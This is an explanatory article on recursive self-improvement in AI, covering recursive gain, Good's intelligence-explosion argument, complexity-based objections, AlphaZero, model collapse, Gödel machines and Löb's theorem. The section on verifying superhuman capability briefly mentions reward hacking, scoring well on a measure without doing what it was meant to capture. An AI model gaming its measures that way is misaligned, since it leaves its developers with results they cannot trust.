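# Recursive Self-Improvement of Learning Algorithms and the Verification of Superhuman Capability

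## What do recursive self-improvement and superhuman capability mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to produce a successor that is better than it is at producing successors. Superhuman capability is performance above that of the best human experts on a stated class of problems, under stated limits on time and resources. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have suspected that recursive self-improvement would lead to superhuman capability, perhaps very quickly. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what improves when an AI system gets better.

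Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations containing many adjustable numbers called weights. A learning algorithm is the procedure a system uses to improve its performance from data and experience. For a neural network, the procedure is roughly to feed in an example, compare the network's output with the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this many times produces a trained model, which is the network with its final weights. A large language model learns this way to predict how a text continues, and further training prepares it for conversation or programming. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out tasks with many steps.

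All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used. Training compute is used to set the model's weights, experimental compute to test ideas for better training, and inference compute to run the finished model. A developer can improve a model by using more or better data, more compute, or a better learning algorithm. The algorithm is usually measured by its algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, and cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models. Most of this improvement came from many small changes. Human researchers did the work for most of that time, so the figures alone are evidence that learning algorithms have improved, but not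 that the improvement was recursive.

### Improvement and recursive improvement

A chess engine, a program that plays chess, illustrates the difference, and *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) returns to one several times. With ten minutes a move instead of one, the engine will usually play better, but only while it has the extra time. Suppose it instead runs a table-builder overnight, a second program that works out whether best play wins, draws or loses for every position with only a few pieces left. From then on the engine can look up the answers, and each further night spent on another set of pieces makes it stronger. The builder itself, however, does not change. Ordinary training of a neural network is also improvement by a fixed procedure, since the weights keep changing while the rule for changing them stays as its programmers wrote it.

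Now suppose that the engine comes with a programming agent, and that the two together rewrite the builder itself so that each new table takes half as much computation. The system has improved the procedure by which it improves, but this is not yet enough to call it recursive.

Recursive gain is how much less work a successor needs for its next improvement than its predecessor needed for a comparable one. Call the original system A and the system with the rewritten builder B. Suppose A spent 100 hours of computation finding the rewrite, which halved the computation needed to build tables. B might need only 80 hours to halve it again, because testing a candidate rewrite means building trial tables, and B builds them with less computation. The recursive gain would then be 20 hours. But B might need 150 hours, because A has already found the easy savings. There would then be no recursive gain,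 even though B plays better chess than A and builds its tables with half the computation.

Sunehag puts two conditions on positive recursive gain. The predecessor must have helped to produce the successor, so that changing some part of A would have changed how B came about. And for an improvement of a given size *q*, with the same information supplied from outside, the least work that suffices must fall:

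*w*<sub>B</sub>(*q*) < *w*<sub>A</sub>(*q*)

A successor also passes if it can make a larger improvement than A could on the same budget. The size *q* always measures improvement over the system doing the improving, because a fixed target would get nearer with every step, whether or not the steps got easier. Recursive self-improvement is then positive recursive gain sustained along a chain of systems, each of which helps build the next.

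The criterion is weaker than it may sound. Sunehag describes a small search program that meets it for a chosen finite number of rounds by sorting a catalogue of words as it searches, so that each search leaves less work for the next. The program will only ever look up words. Savings alone also cannot sustain a chain of improvements indefinitely. If the first improvement takes *w*<sub>0</sub> steps of computation and every successor saves at least one step, the work can fall at most *w*<sub>0</sub> − 1 times. A longer chain requires bigger improvements or more information.

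Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses a stricter definition, under which a recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better" and in theory avoids diminishing returns. Yampolskiy's example of a system that falls short is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The compiler improves itself a little faster each time, but the improvements get smaller. Buying more memory does not meet Yampolskiy's definition either, though engineering a faster kind of memory would. This is consistent with Sunehag's accounting, in which extra hardware lets a system do more work in a day but does not change the amount of work each improvement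 takes.

### Good's argument

Most discussions of runaway improvement start from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. The argument itself takes only a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes it and fills in the steps that Good left out, in what is probably the most careful reconstruction, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. With those steps added, it runs:

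1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The same holds for the machine it designs, and for each one after that.
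6. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three lines are hard to dispute, since the third follows from a definition and a truism. They don't establish whether anyone will build the machine, and Good's forecast that it would happen before 2000 was wrong. Line 4 is also plausible. The step from "can design a better machine" (lines 4 and 5) to "explosion" (line 6) needs more support, because it depends on how much better the new machine is.

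Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. It could also fail through diminishing returns. Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never gets past about 1.21, so intelligence ends up only about 21 per cent above its starting point, even though every machine designs a better one and line 5 stays true. At a steady 10 per cent, a hundred generations would multiply intelligence nearly fourteen thousand times. An economist would state the difference as an elasticity, the percentage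 change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. A one per cent gain in one generation leads to a gain of half a per cent in the next when returns shrink in this way, and a full one per cent when they hold steady.

Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, grants that people may one day build a human-level AI, which could then build another of the same level. This also does not imply that either the people or the AI could improve themselves without limit.

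Chalmers defends the argument by pointing out that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for one kind of system over perhaps a hundred steps, not for all systems or indefinitely. This is a fair reply, but someone still has to show that the thesis holds for that many steps, and Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has. Past growth is a poor guide to future growth. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad's objection rightly puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, but it does not show that AI progress must level off soon. Thorstad also disputes the prediction of a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which is far more than superhuman capability on a stated class of problems requires.

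Writers also disagree about what would count as an intelligence explosion. Good meant runaway improvement by machines that design better machines, while some economists reserve the phrase for growth without limit in finite time. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and therefore work faster. If their speed doubles after every two years of their own working time, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years if physics allowed it. A more modest idea is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Whether this happens depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the research problems get harder.

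### From "seed AI" to "RSI"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, coined the term "seed AI" after the argument had already been made. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention, probably from a very modest beginning. The term was in use by November 1999, when Yudkowsky disputed another mailing-list subscriber's account of it in *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), and it later became a section heading in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). In an exchange preserved in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (Yudkowsky, 2002), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished full seed AI from systems that modify themselves as the human brain does, with low-level learning algorithms that stay fixed. The chess engine belongs with these systems because its table-builder does not change.

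In a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a process capable of improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", and that progress at anything like the human pace was very unlikely. Chalmers's shrinking series is an example of flatlining.

The phrase, often shortened to RSI, has since become popular and is now used rather loosely. Genewein and colleagues describe weak recursive loops that are arguably already running, such as AI help with research code, automatic tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design. They expect the most dramatic effects from systems that improve themselves fully autonomously. In their account, improvement can come through code, through data that one generation of models leaves for the next, or through division of labour among many agents. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic,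 the developer of the Claude models, wrote that year that RSI systems did not yet exist, so it presumably meant something much closer to full automation.

AI assistance and full automation can both occur without recursive gain. A model that helps write training code does not necessarily reduce the resources needed for the next comparable advance. Sunehag considers a successor that needs fewer human hours for an improvement than its predecessor did, but more computation. If human hours were the bottleneck, progress speeds up even though each advance takes more computation than the last. A laboratory with no human researchers could still be in this position. It therefore seems best to call help "AI assistance", to call research without people "full automation", and to keep "recursive self-improvement" for a process that shows recursive gain from one generation to the next, whoever else contributes.

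### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

Even a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, so a claim of superhuman capability means little unless it specifies the class of tasks, the people in the comparison and the resources each side may use.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence, the most ambitious version of the claim to superhuman capability, by comparing a system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using only the technology of 2010. The system must reliably outperform them on virtually all tasks of human interest, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at Go.

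Without the restriction to 2010 technology, a system could stop counting as superhuman without changing at all. Suppose a system beats the experts under the restriction. If the experts could then use any technology they could invent and take as long as they liked, they could build a superintelligence of their own and give it the problem. The contest would end in a draw, and the original system would no longer count as superhuman. The same thing happens in chess when a player may consult a copy of the opposing engine.

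The machine's resources matter just as much. In September 2026, as Sunehag recounts, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. The agents had worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is strong evidence of what that many agents can do in that time, but it doesn't show what one of them could do in an afternoon. Changing the resources can even reverse a ranking, since one chess engine may be stronger than another with a second per move but weaker with an hour per move. Hints should be counted too, because a system that receives half of the solution has less left to find.

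One way to establish that a system is superhuman on stated terms is to prove something about the program. If a theorem guarantees that the table-builder labels every position correctly, then an engine that follows the table will never throw away a win in those positions, and no one needs to test it against an opponent. A proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step of a formal proof, protects against mistakes in the reasoning but not against proving the wrong theorem.

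Another way is to check the answers. A club player who would never have found a forced mate in six moves can still follow it reply by reply and confirm that it works. The player is then acting as a verifier, which is a person, program or procedure that decides whether an answer or a change is good. This works because the mate is easier to check than to find. The player has no such way to check the engine's opinion that a quiet position slightly favours White.

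A test compares a system's score with a human baseline, the score of people of stated skill on the same tasks under stated conditions. A chess engine might play a hundred games against grandmasters, or a model might work through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testing requires neither a theorem nor an answer that anyone can check, but it only samples a system's performance, and it invites reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what its makers meant it to capture. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of good measures above the human level among the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, because a process without a reliable signal of what is better may stall or degenerate.

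Finally, one can observe a system's effects outside any test, such as whether a laboratory that relies on it makes discoveries faster. Most people ultimately care about these effects, but they can have many causes. For example, a laboratory may speed up because it bought more chips.

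## Can a program become more capable without new information from outside?

The test for recursive gain compares two systems that receive the same information from outside. In the extreme case they receive none, and a program has only itself to work on. Such a program can still become more capable, although there is one important kind of knowledge it cannot gain. Some writers argue that it cannot improve at all, because a calculation never yields more than its starting point already determines. The mathematics behind this objection is correct, but most of what they infer from it is wrong.

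### The complexity argument

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits (binary digits), because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Using a different programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*.

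Now let a deterministic program, one in which each step fixes the next, rewrite itself without any input. Call everything in its memory at the start *x*<sub>0</sub>, and everything there after *t* steps *x*<sub>t</sub>. Anyone who has *x*<sub>0</sub> and the number *t* can recover *x*<sub>t</sub> by running the program for *t* steps and printing the memory. That recipe is itself a program, so

*K*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) ≤ *K*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) + *K*(*t*) + *c*

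where *c* is the length of the instructions for running and printing. Writing down *t* takes roughly log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits. The general rule, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state for any computable transformation, is that the transformation adds at most the length of its own description, plus a constant. A machine that takes a billion steps a second for a hundred years takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps, a number that fits into 62 bits. A century of self-modification could therefore add about as much complexity as eight characters of text.

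The programmer Matt Mahoney begins a list of arguments against recursive self-improvement with the claim that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*). In a later paper, which Yampolskiy summarises, Mahoney describes a program *P*<sub>1</sub> that outputs *P*<sub>2</sub>, which outputs *P*<sub>3</sub>, and so on, with each program scoring higher on a fixed goal than the one before. Since *P*<sub>1</sub> and the number *n* are enough to reconstruct *P*<sub>n</sub>, complexity grows no faster than log *n*, so a million generations add at most about 20 bits. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice, even if recursive self-improvement is possible in theory.

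A Twitter user, atroyn, claimed that recursive self-improvement is impossible. The blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and disputes the argument. According to atroyn, intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly, and predicting more of the world takes a more complex program. The conclusion is that no program can produce one more intelligent than itself, because none can produce one more complex than itself.

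### Why a better program need not be more complex

Atroyn's argument fails at its second step. One reader of the post imagines a program that predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred stored measurements. A program that uses the formula for a parabola is shorter and predicts better. A program can also be complex because it stores several megabytes of mistakes. Yudkowsky had made the same point in the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*: "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too."

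A defender can repair the step by assuming that the first program is the shortest one that predicts at least as well as it does. Any better predictor must then be at least as long. But a program written by people or produced by training is very unlikely to be that compact. Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be highly complex, so a program's complexity does limit what it can learn. A system can still improve a great deal before it reaches that limit.

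A more basic problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores time. It measures the length of the shortest program, whether that program runs for a second or for billions of years. A few lines of chess rules, plus a definition of best play, determine every entry in an endgame table like the one the chess engine's table-builder makes, but computing those entries takes an enormous amount of work. Sunehag calls the missing quantity computational depth, building on the physicist Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth. It is the least work needed to produce an output from a description close to the shortest possible. The endgame table has great depth despite its low complexity. A random string is highly complex but has hardly any depth, because its shortest program simply stores the string and prints it.

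Information and computation can substitute for each other, and in one of Sunehag's examples the tradeoff can be calculated exactly. A system has to find a hidden string of *n* bits by testing candidates in order with a program that accepts only that string. If the system is given the first λ bits as a hint, the search takes at most 2<sup>*n*−λ</sup> tests, so each bit of the hint halves the maximum. For a 40-bit string, the maximum is about a trillion tests without a hint, about a billion with a 10-bit hint, and one with all 40 bits. Because the checking program already determines the answer, a system that finishes the search and stores the string gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity, but it can now immediately answer a question that previously took up to about a trillion tests.

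The gain can also be a faster method rather than a stored answer. Sunehag considers a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. In each round, every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and becomes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 rounds by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of rounds is a power of two, the contributions from the cells in between cancel, so the answer depends only on the starting values of the cell itself and the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this fact reads those two values and adds them by the same rule. It is a few lines long, works for rows of any length, and contains only what already followed from the rule.

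Sunehag calls what improved in both cases "grasp", meaning the performance a system can reach at each work budget when the information it gets from outside stays the same. One system has a better grasp of a task than another if it does at least as well at every budget and better at some. Two chess engines that would both play perfectly with unlimited time can differ enormously in how well they play in the limited time available in practice, and therefore in grasp.

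A related argument also fails once a work budget is set. Yampolskiy sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. Mahoney lists a similar claim, that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart. Yudkowsky compares the argument to saying that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The contradiction disappears if "can solve" means "can solve within an hour", because a program might spend a year building a successor that then solves this problem, and many like it, in an hour each.

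Following Bennett, Sunehag shows that if a system could replay its whole chain of improvements from the beginning, the depth of the final result, measured from that starting point, cannot exceed the total computation in the chain plus the overhead of the replay. A program that receives no outside information therefore cannot reach a deep result with little computation, however cleverly it reorganises itself. On questions that calculation can settle, such a program is limited by compute, not information.

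### AlphaZero

Yudkowsky illustrates how a closed system can gain ability with a program of about 400 bits that simulates a universe, in which life evolves, founds civilisations and does mathematics. This needs practically unlimited computation, so it establishes only that no law of information prevents such gains. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, showed that a closed system can gain ability with a feasible amount of computation.

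AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimated the final result and gave a probability for each legal move. A search used these outputs to look ahead along promising lines, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself using this search. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's preferred moves and the games' results. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better moves to learn from.

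*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, an engine already much stronger than any human player, and lost none. Critics complained that the match settings handicapped Stockfish, which matters for ranking the engines but not for comparing AlphaZero with people. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. This ratio overstates the reduction in computation, because AlphaZero does far more arithmetic per position, but the network's learned judgement had clearly replaced a great deal of looking ahead.

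Finzi and colleagues treat this as a paradox for information theory, because short rules and a short learning algorithm produced, without any human games, megabytes of weights that encode openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. A comment on the post about atroyn points out that AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10<sup>20</sup> games have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, since the source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games. This assumes that the random choices in self-play come from a deterministic generator. The two versions still differ for anyone who wants to play now rather than after 10<sup>20</sup> more games. Finzi and colleagues resolve the paradox as Sunehag does, by limiting the observer's computation.

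Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules are a perfect simulator, so nothing about the game has to be learned by observation. They also score every finished game correctly with almost no computation, and a program cannot trick them into recording a false win. AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always equally strong and the games stay instructive as it improves. Each game takes little enough computation that it can play millions. Chess also has patterns to find, which helped. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and about 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, which is far too many to memorise. The network had to learn regularities that carry over from one position to another, and the same design did so in chess, shogi and Go.

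AlphaZero is good evidence that a closed system can gain ability. But its learning rule, like the original table-builder, never changed, so AlphaZero doesn't show whether a closed system could also improve how it learns.

### Facts that no calculation supplies

Suppose that someone tosses a coin and hides it. A program that has not seen the coin cannot work out how it landed. Nor can any successor that it designs, no matter how intelligent. The objection is right about facts of this kind, and information theory makes the point precise. Let *W* be some state of the world, *X* the data that someone has collected about it, and *Y* anything that a program computes from *X*. The data processing inequality then says

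*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. Processing can preserve what the data reveal about the world or lose some of it, but it cannot add to it. The side effects of an untested drug and the wishes of a customer who has never stated them are in the same position as the coin, unless existing data already give them away.

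Suppose a program has to find a hidden 40-bit string. If it has a checker that recognizes the right string, it can find the string in at most about a trillion tests, without being given any of the 40 bits. Without the checker, it can't tell the right string from the wrong ones, so someone has to supply every bit. Chess, formal mathematics and much of programming have such checkers. In medicine the nearest equivalent is often a clinical trial, which takes years and brings in new information as it runs.

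How much this restricts a real system depends on how much of the available information it has not yet used. No program draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, and according to the comment about AlphaZero, probably none has watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube. The same data can also yield more when it is arranged differently. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on one collection of online chess games, placing the moves either before or after the final position. Putting the final position first made the text harder to predict, because the models had to work backwards to the moves, but they extracted more structure from it. The difference appeared only with larger compute budgets.

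Most proposals for self-improving AI do not involve a closed system. In a message to the same mailing list in September 2008, Mahoney suggested reserving "recursive self-improvement" for systems that use no outside information beyond what they had at the start, which excludes evolution, human education and machine learning. A laboratory whose AI system runs experiments and learns from the results would not qualify under this definition. Such a system can keep learning about the world, but only as fast as its experiments produce results.

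### Models that train on their own output

Language models increasingly learn from text that language models wrote. The data processing inequality suggests that this could lose information about the original text that later models cannot recover. For example, a model might learn word frequencies from a sample of 100 words and then write the next sample of 100 for another model to learn from. A word with a true frequency of one per cent has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of not appearing in a given sample. If it is missing, the next model gives it a frequency of zero, and no later model can bring it back.

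Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found this effect in real models and named it model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a tenth of the original articles in each round greatly reduced the damage.

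Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally throw away their old data. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error grows steadily if each round's synthetic data replace the previous data, but stays below a fixed limit if the synthetic data are added to the previous data. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. These results are convincing evidence that keeping old data prevents collapse, but they do not show that a model gains anything from its own text, since the original data keep the error down.

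For a model to improve, something has to separate its good outputs from its bad ones, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent short programming puzzles and then solve them. Some puzzles involved predicting a program's output, and others involved finding an input that leads to a given output. A Python interpreter ran the code to check the answers. The model received the most reward for inventing puzzles that it could solve only some of the time, which kept the difficulty near the limit of its ability. It used no human-written problems in this stage of training, yet its average score on coding and mathematics tests was higher than those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of such problems.

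A weaker judge gives less durable results. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model set mathematics problems for another, and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. Scores on mathematics tests rose, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 per cent in three rounds, so the solver was increasingly trained on its own mistakes.

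Some of the improvement in experiments like these may come from the model doing more reliably what it could already do occasionally. That can still be very useful. In one of Sunehag's examples, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs 22 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its success rate to two in five, it needs only 5.

A program needs data it can learn from as well as a good judge. Finzi and colleagues showed how much data can differ in this respect, using rows of cells that follow simple rules, much like Sunehag's. They ran three rules for 48 rounds on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The three programs were almost equally short and used the same amount of computation. Under the first rule, the models learned everything almost at once, because there was little to learn. Under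 the second, they could not distinguish the rows from random ones and made no progress. Only under the third did they keep learning throughout training. Finzi and colleagues measure how much there is to learn from data by its "epiplexity", roughly the length of the best model of the data that can run within a given time limit. They advise anyone generating useful synthetic data to avoid transformations that are easy to reverse, though the second rule shows that a transformation can be hard to reverse and still produce data the models can't learn from.

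The puzzle-writing models had already learned from a large amount of human text, whereas AlphaZero's network began with random weights. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may get around a shortage of good data by training on what their systems generate through interaction, in simulations and in the real world. Only interaction with the real world brings in facts that the developers did not already have. Developers also continue to buy information from people. According to Sunehag, the data company Scale AI reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the attempts. Experts in each field help build these environments, and much of what they contribute is a way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

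## Can a program prove that its next version will be better?

The strictest way to check a program's rewrite of itself is to require a mathematical proof that the rewrite is an improvement before making it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that works this way, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It can prove that some rewrites are useful, but nobody knows how to find such a proof for most changes to a learning system. A program also cannot, in general, prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable if that reasoning is as powerful as its own. Most people who build self-improving systems therefore use statistical tests instead, which carry some risk of error.

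### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, *Gödel Machines*, 2003) starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the software, including the proof searcher itself. If the chess engine were a Gödel machine, the engine and its table-builder would be the problem solver, and a faster table-builder would be one possible rewrite.

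The searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. Some state how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others give the memory's initial contents, including the program's own code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. Further axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the environment. Those about the environment may be as vague as a set of probability distributions that could govern it. The remaining axioms define the goal as a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise. This is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime, taking into account the resources that computation uses.

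A rewrite then happens in four steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, which may replace any or all of the current software.
2. It builds a proof one line at a time. Each line is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or records what some part of the memory contains at that moment. The machine has no instruction for adding any other kind of line.
3. A checking routine tests whether the last line is a "target theorem", which has the form *u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*), where *u* is the utility.
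4. If it is, and there is still time before *t*, the routine changes a single bit from 0 to 1 and hands control to the candidate.

The lines that record memory contents include information from outside the machine, because the machine stores its observations in memory. They also save work, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

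Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", provided that the axioms are consistent. Here, "globally optimal" means that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The comparison includes waiting because "do not switch" means carrying on with the current program, which would keep searching. Suppose a rewrite would double the engine's speed but delete the proof searcher just before it would have found a rewrite ten times better. Waiting would have higher utility, so the target theorem would be false.

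The guarantee is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Consistent axioms do not ensure that a rewrite will help in the real world. An axiom stating that a memory chip never fails may be consistent with the others but false, and the machine could use it to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

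### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to install, the searcher may be able to show that switching is better without calculating the utility of either choice. It is much harder to prove that a change to how a neural network learns is an improvement. For example, the effect of making smaller weight adjustments at each step on how well a network plays chess depends on millions of weights and on the games it happens to train on. A proof would require an accurate mathematical model of the whole training process. The axioms can describe chance, so randomness alone does not rule out such a proof.

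Even a short proof can take a very long time to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of the search time that shrinks exponentially with its length. This method is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. In a language with ten instructions, each program of 20 instructions gets a share of one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If one of them needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search may take around 10<sup>23</sup> steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Yampolskiy calls this kind of search computationally infeasible in practice. Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* in 2006 that no practical implementation existed.

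Some improvements cannot be proved. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a program that accepts only proved improvements therefore misses infinitely many real ones. For example, replacing a program that runs forever with one that gives the right answer is an improvement, but no amount of running the old program can confirm that it will never stop. As a result, no procedure can list all true improvements, although a proof searcher can list all the provable ones. If the proof searcher missed only finitely many true improvements, adding those to its output would produce the complete list, which no procedure can do.

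Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes without proof by trying them and measuring the results. Most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come about this way.

### Löb's theorem

A program that plans its own successors has to reason about something much like itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. One obstacle comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

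A consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that all its own proofs can be relied on. Löb showed that such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*. For example, a system that could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

Using Gödel's methods, one can build a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Assume the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". Now suppose *L* is provable. The system can then also prove that *L* is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*, so by the assumption *P* is true. This shows that if *L* is provable, then *P* is true, which is equivalent to *L*. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove *L*, and therefore *P*.

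Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms *S* that the action is safe. A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms but thinks faster. There would be little reason to build B if A could work out in advance everything B will do, so A can prove only that B will take an action *x* only if *S* proves that *x* is safe. To conclude that B is safe, A must also prove "if *S* proves that *x* is safe, then *x* is safe" for every *x* that B might choose. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, so it would have to prove the safety of all B's possible choices itself before building B.

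A can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, as long as *S* is strong enough to prove those axioms sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. But that successor can only approve one whose axioms are weaker still. Suppose there are 100 axiom systems, and each after the first consists of the previous system plus an axiom stating that the previous system is sound. An agent that starts with the strongest system can approve a successor that uses the next strongest, and so on, but the chain ends after 99 successors. B may still be safe, but A cannot prove it this way.

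The difficulty matters for a Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove. It matters much less when the rewrite is a faster program for building a table, because the machine can reason directly about that program's output.

### Tiling agents and probable trust

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors that share their important properties, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found partial solutions in simple logical models. One, called parametric polymorphism, uses a number *k* whose value the axioms never fix. Each agent proves that nothing will go wrong for *k* steps, and the axioms let it rely on its successor's proof for *k* − 1 steps. Adding its own step brings the total back to *k*, so the axioms need not get weaker. According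 to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the basic version requires a goal that can be divided into individual time steps. A goal such as "do X eventually" is harder to handle, because an agent might leave X to its successor, which leaves it to the next one, and so on forever. This procrastination paradox shows that an agent can also rely on its successors too much.

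Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also said that any realistic solution must let an agent approve a successor without predicting its actions. A programmer who loses to a chess engine cannot predict its moves but may still have good reason to expect it to win. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a 2015 report of that name. Their work clarified what a solution would have to do but did not provide one for a realistic agent.

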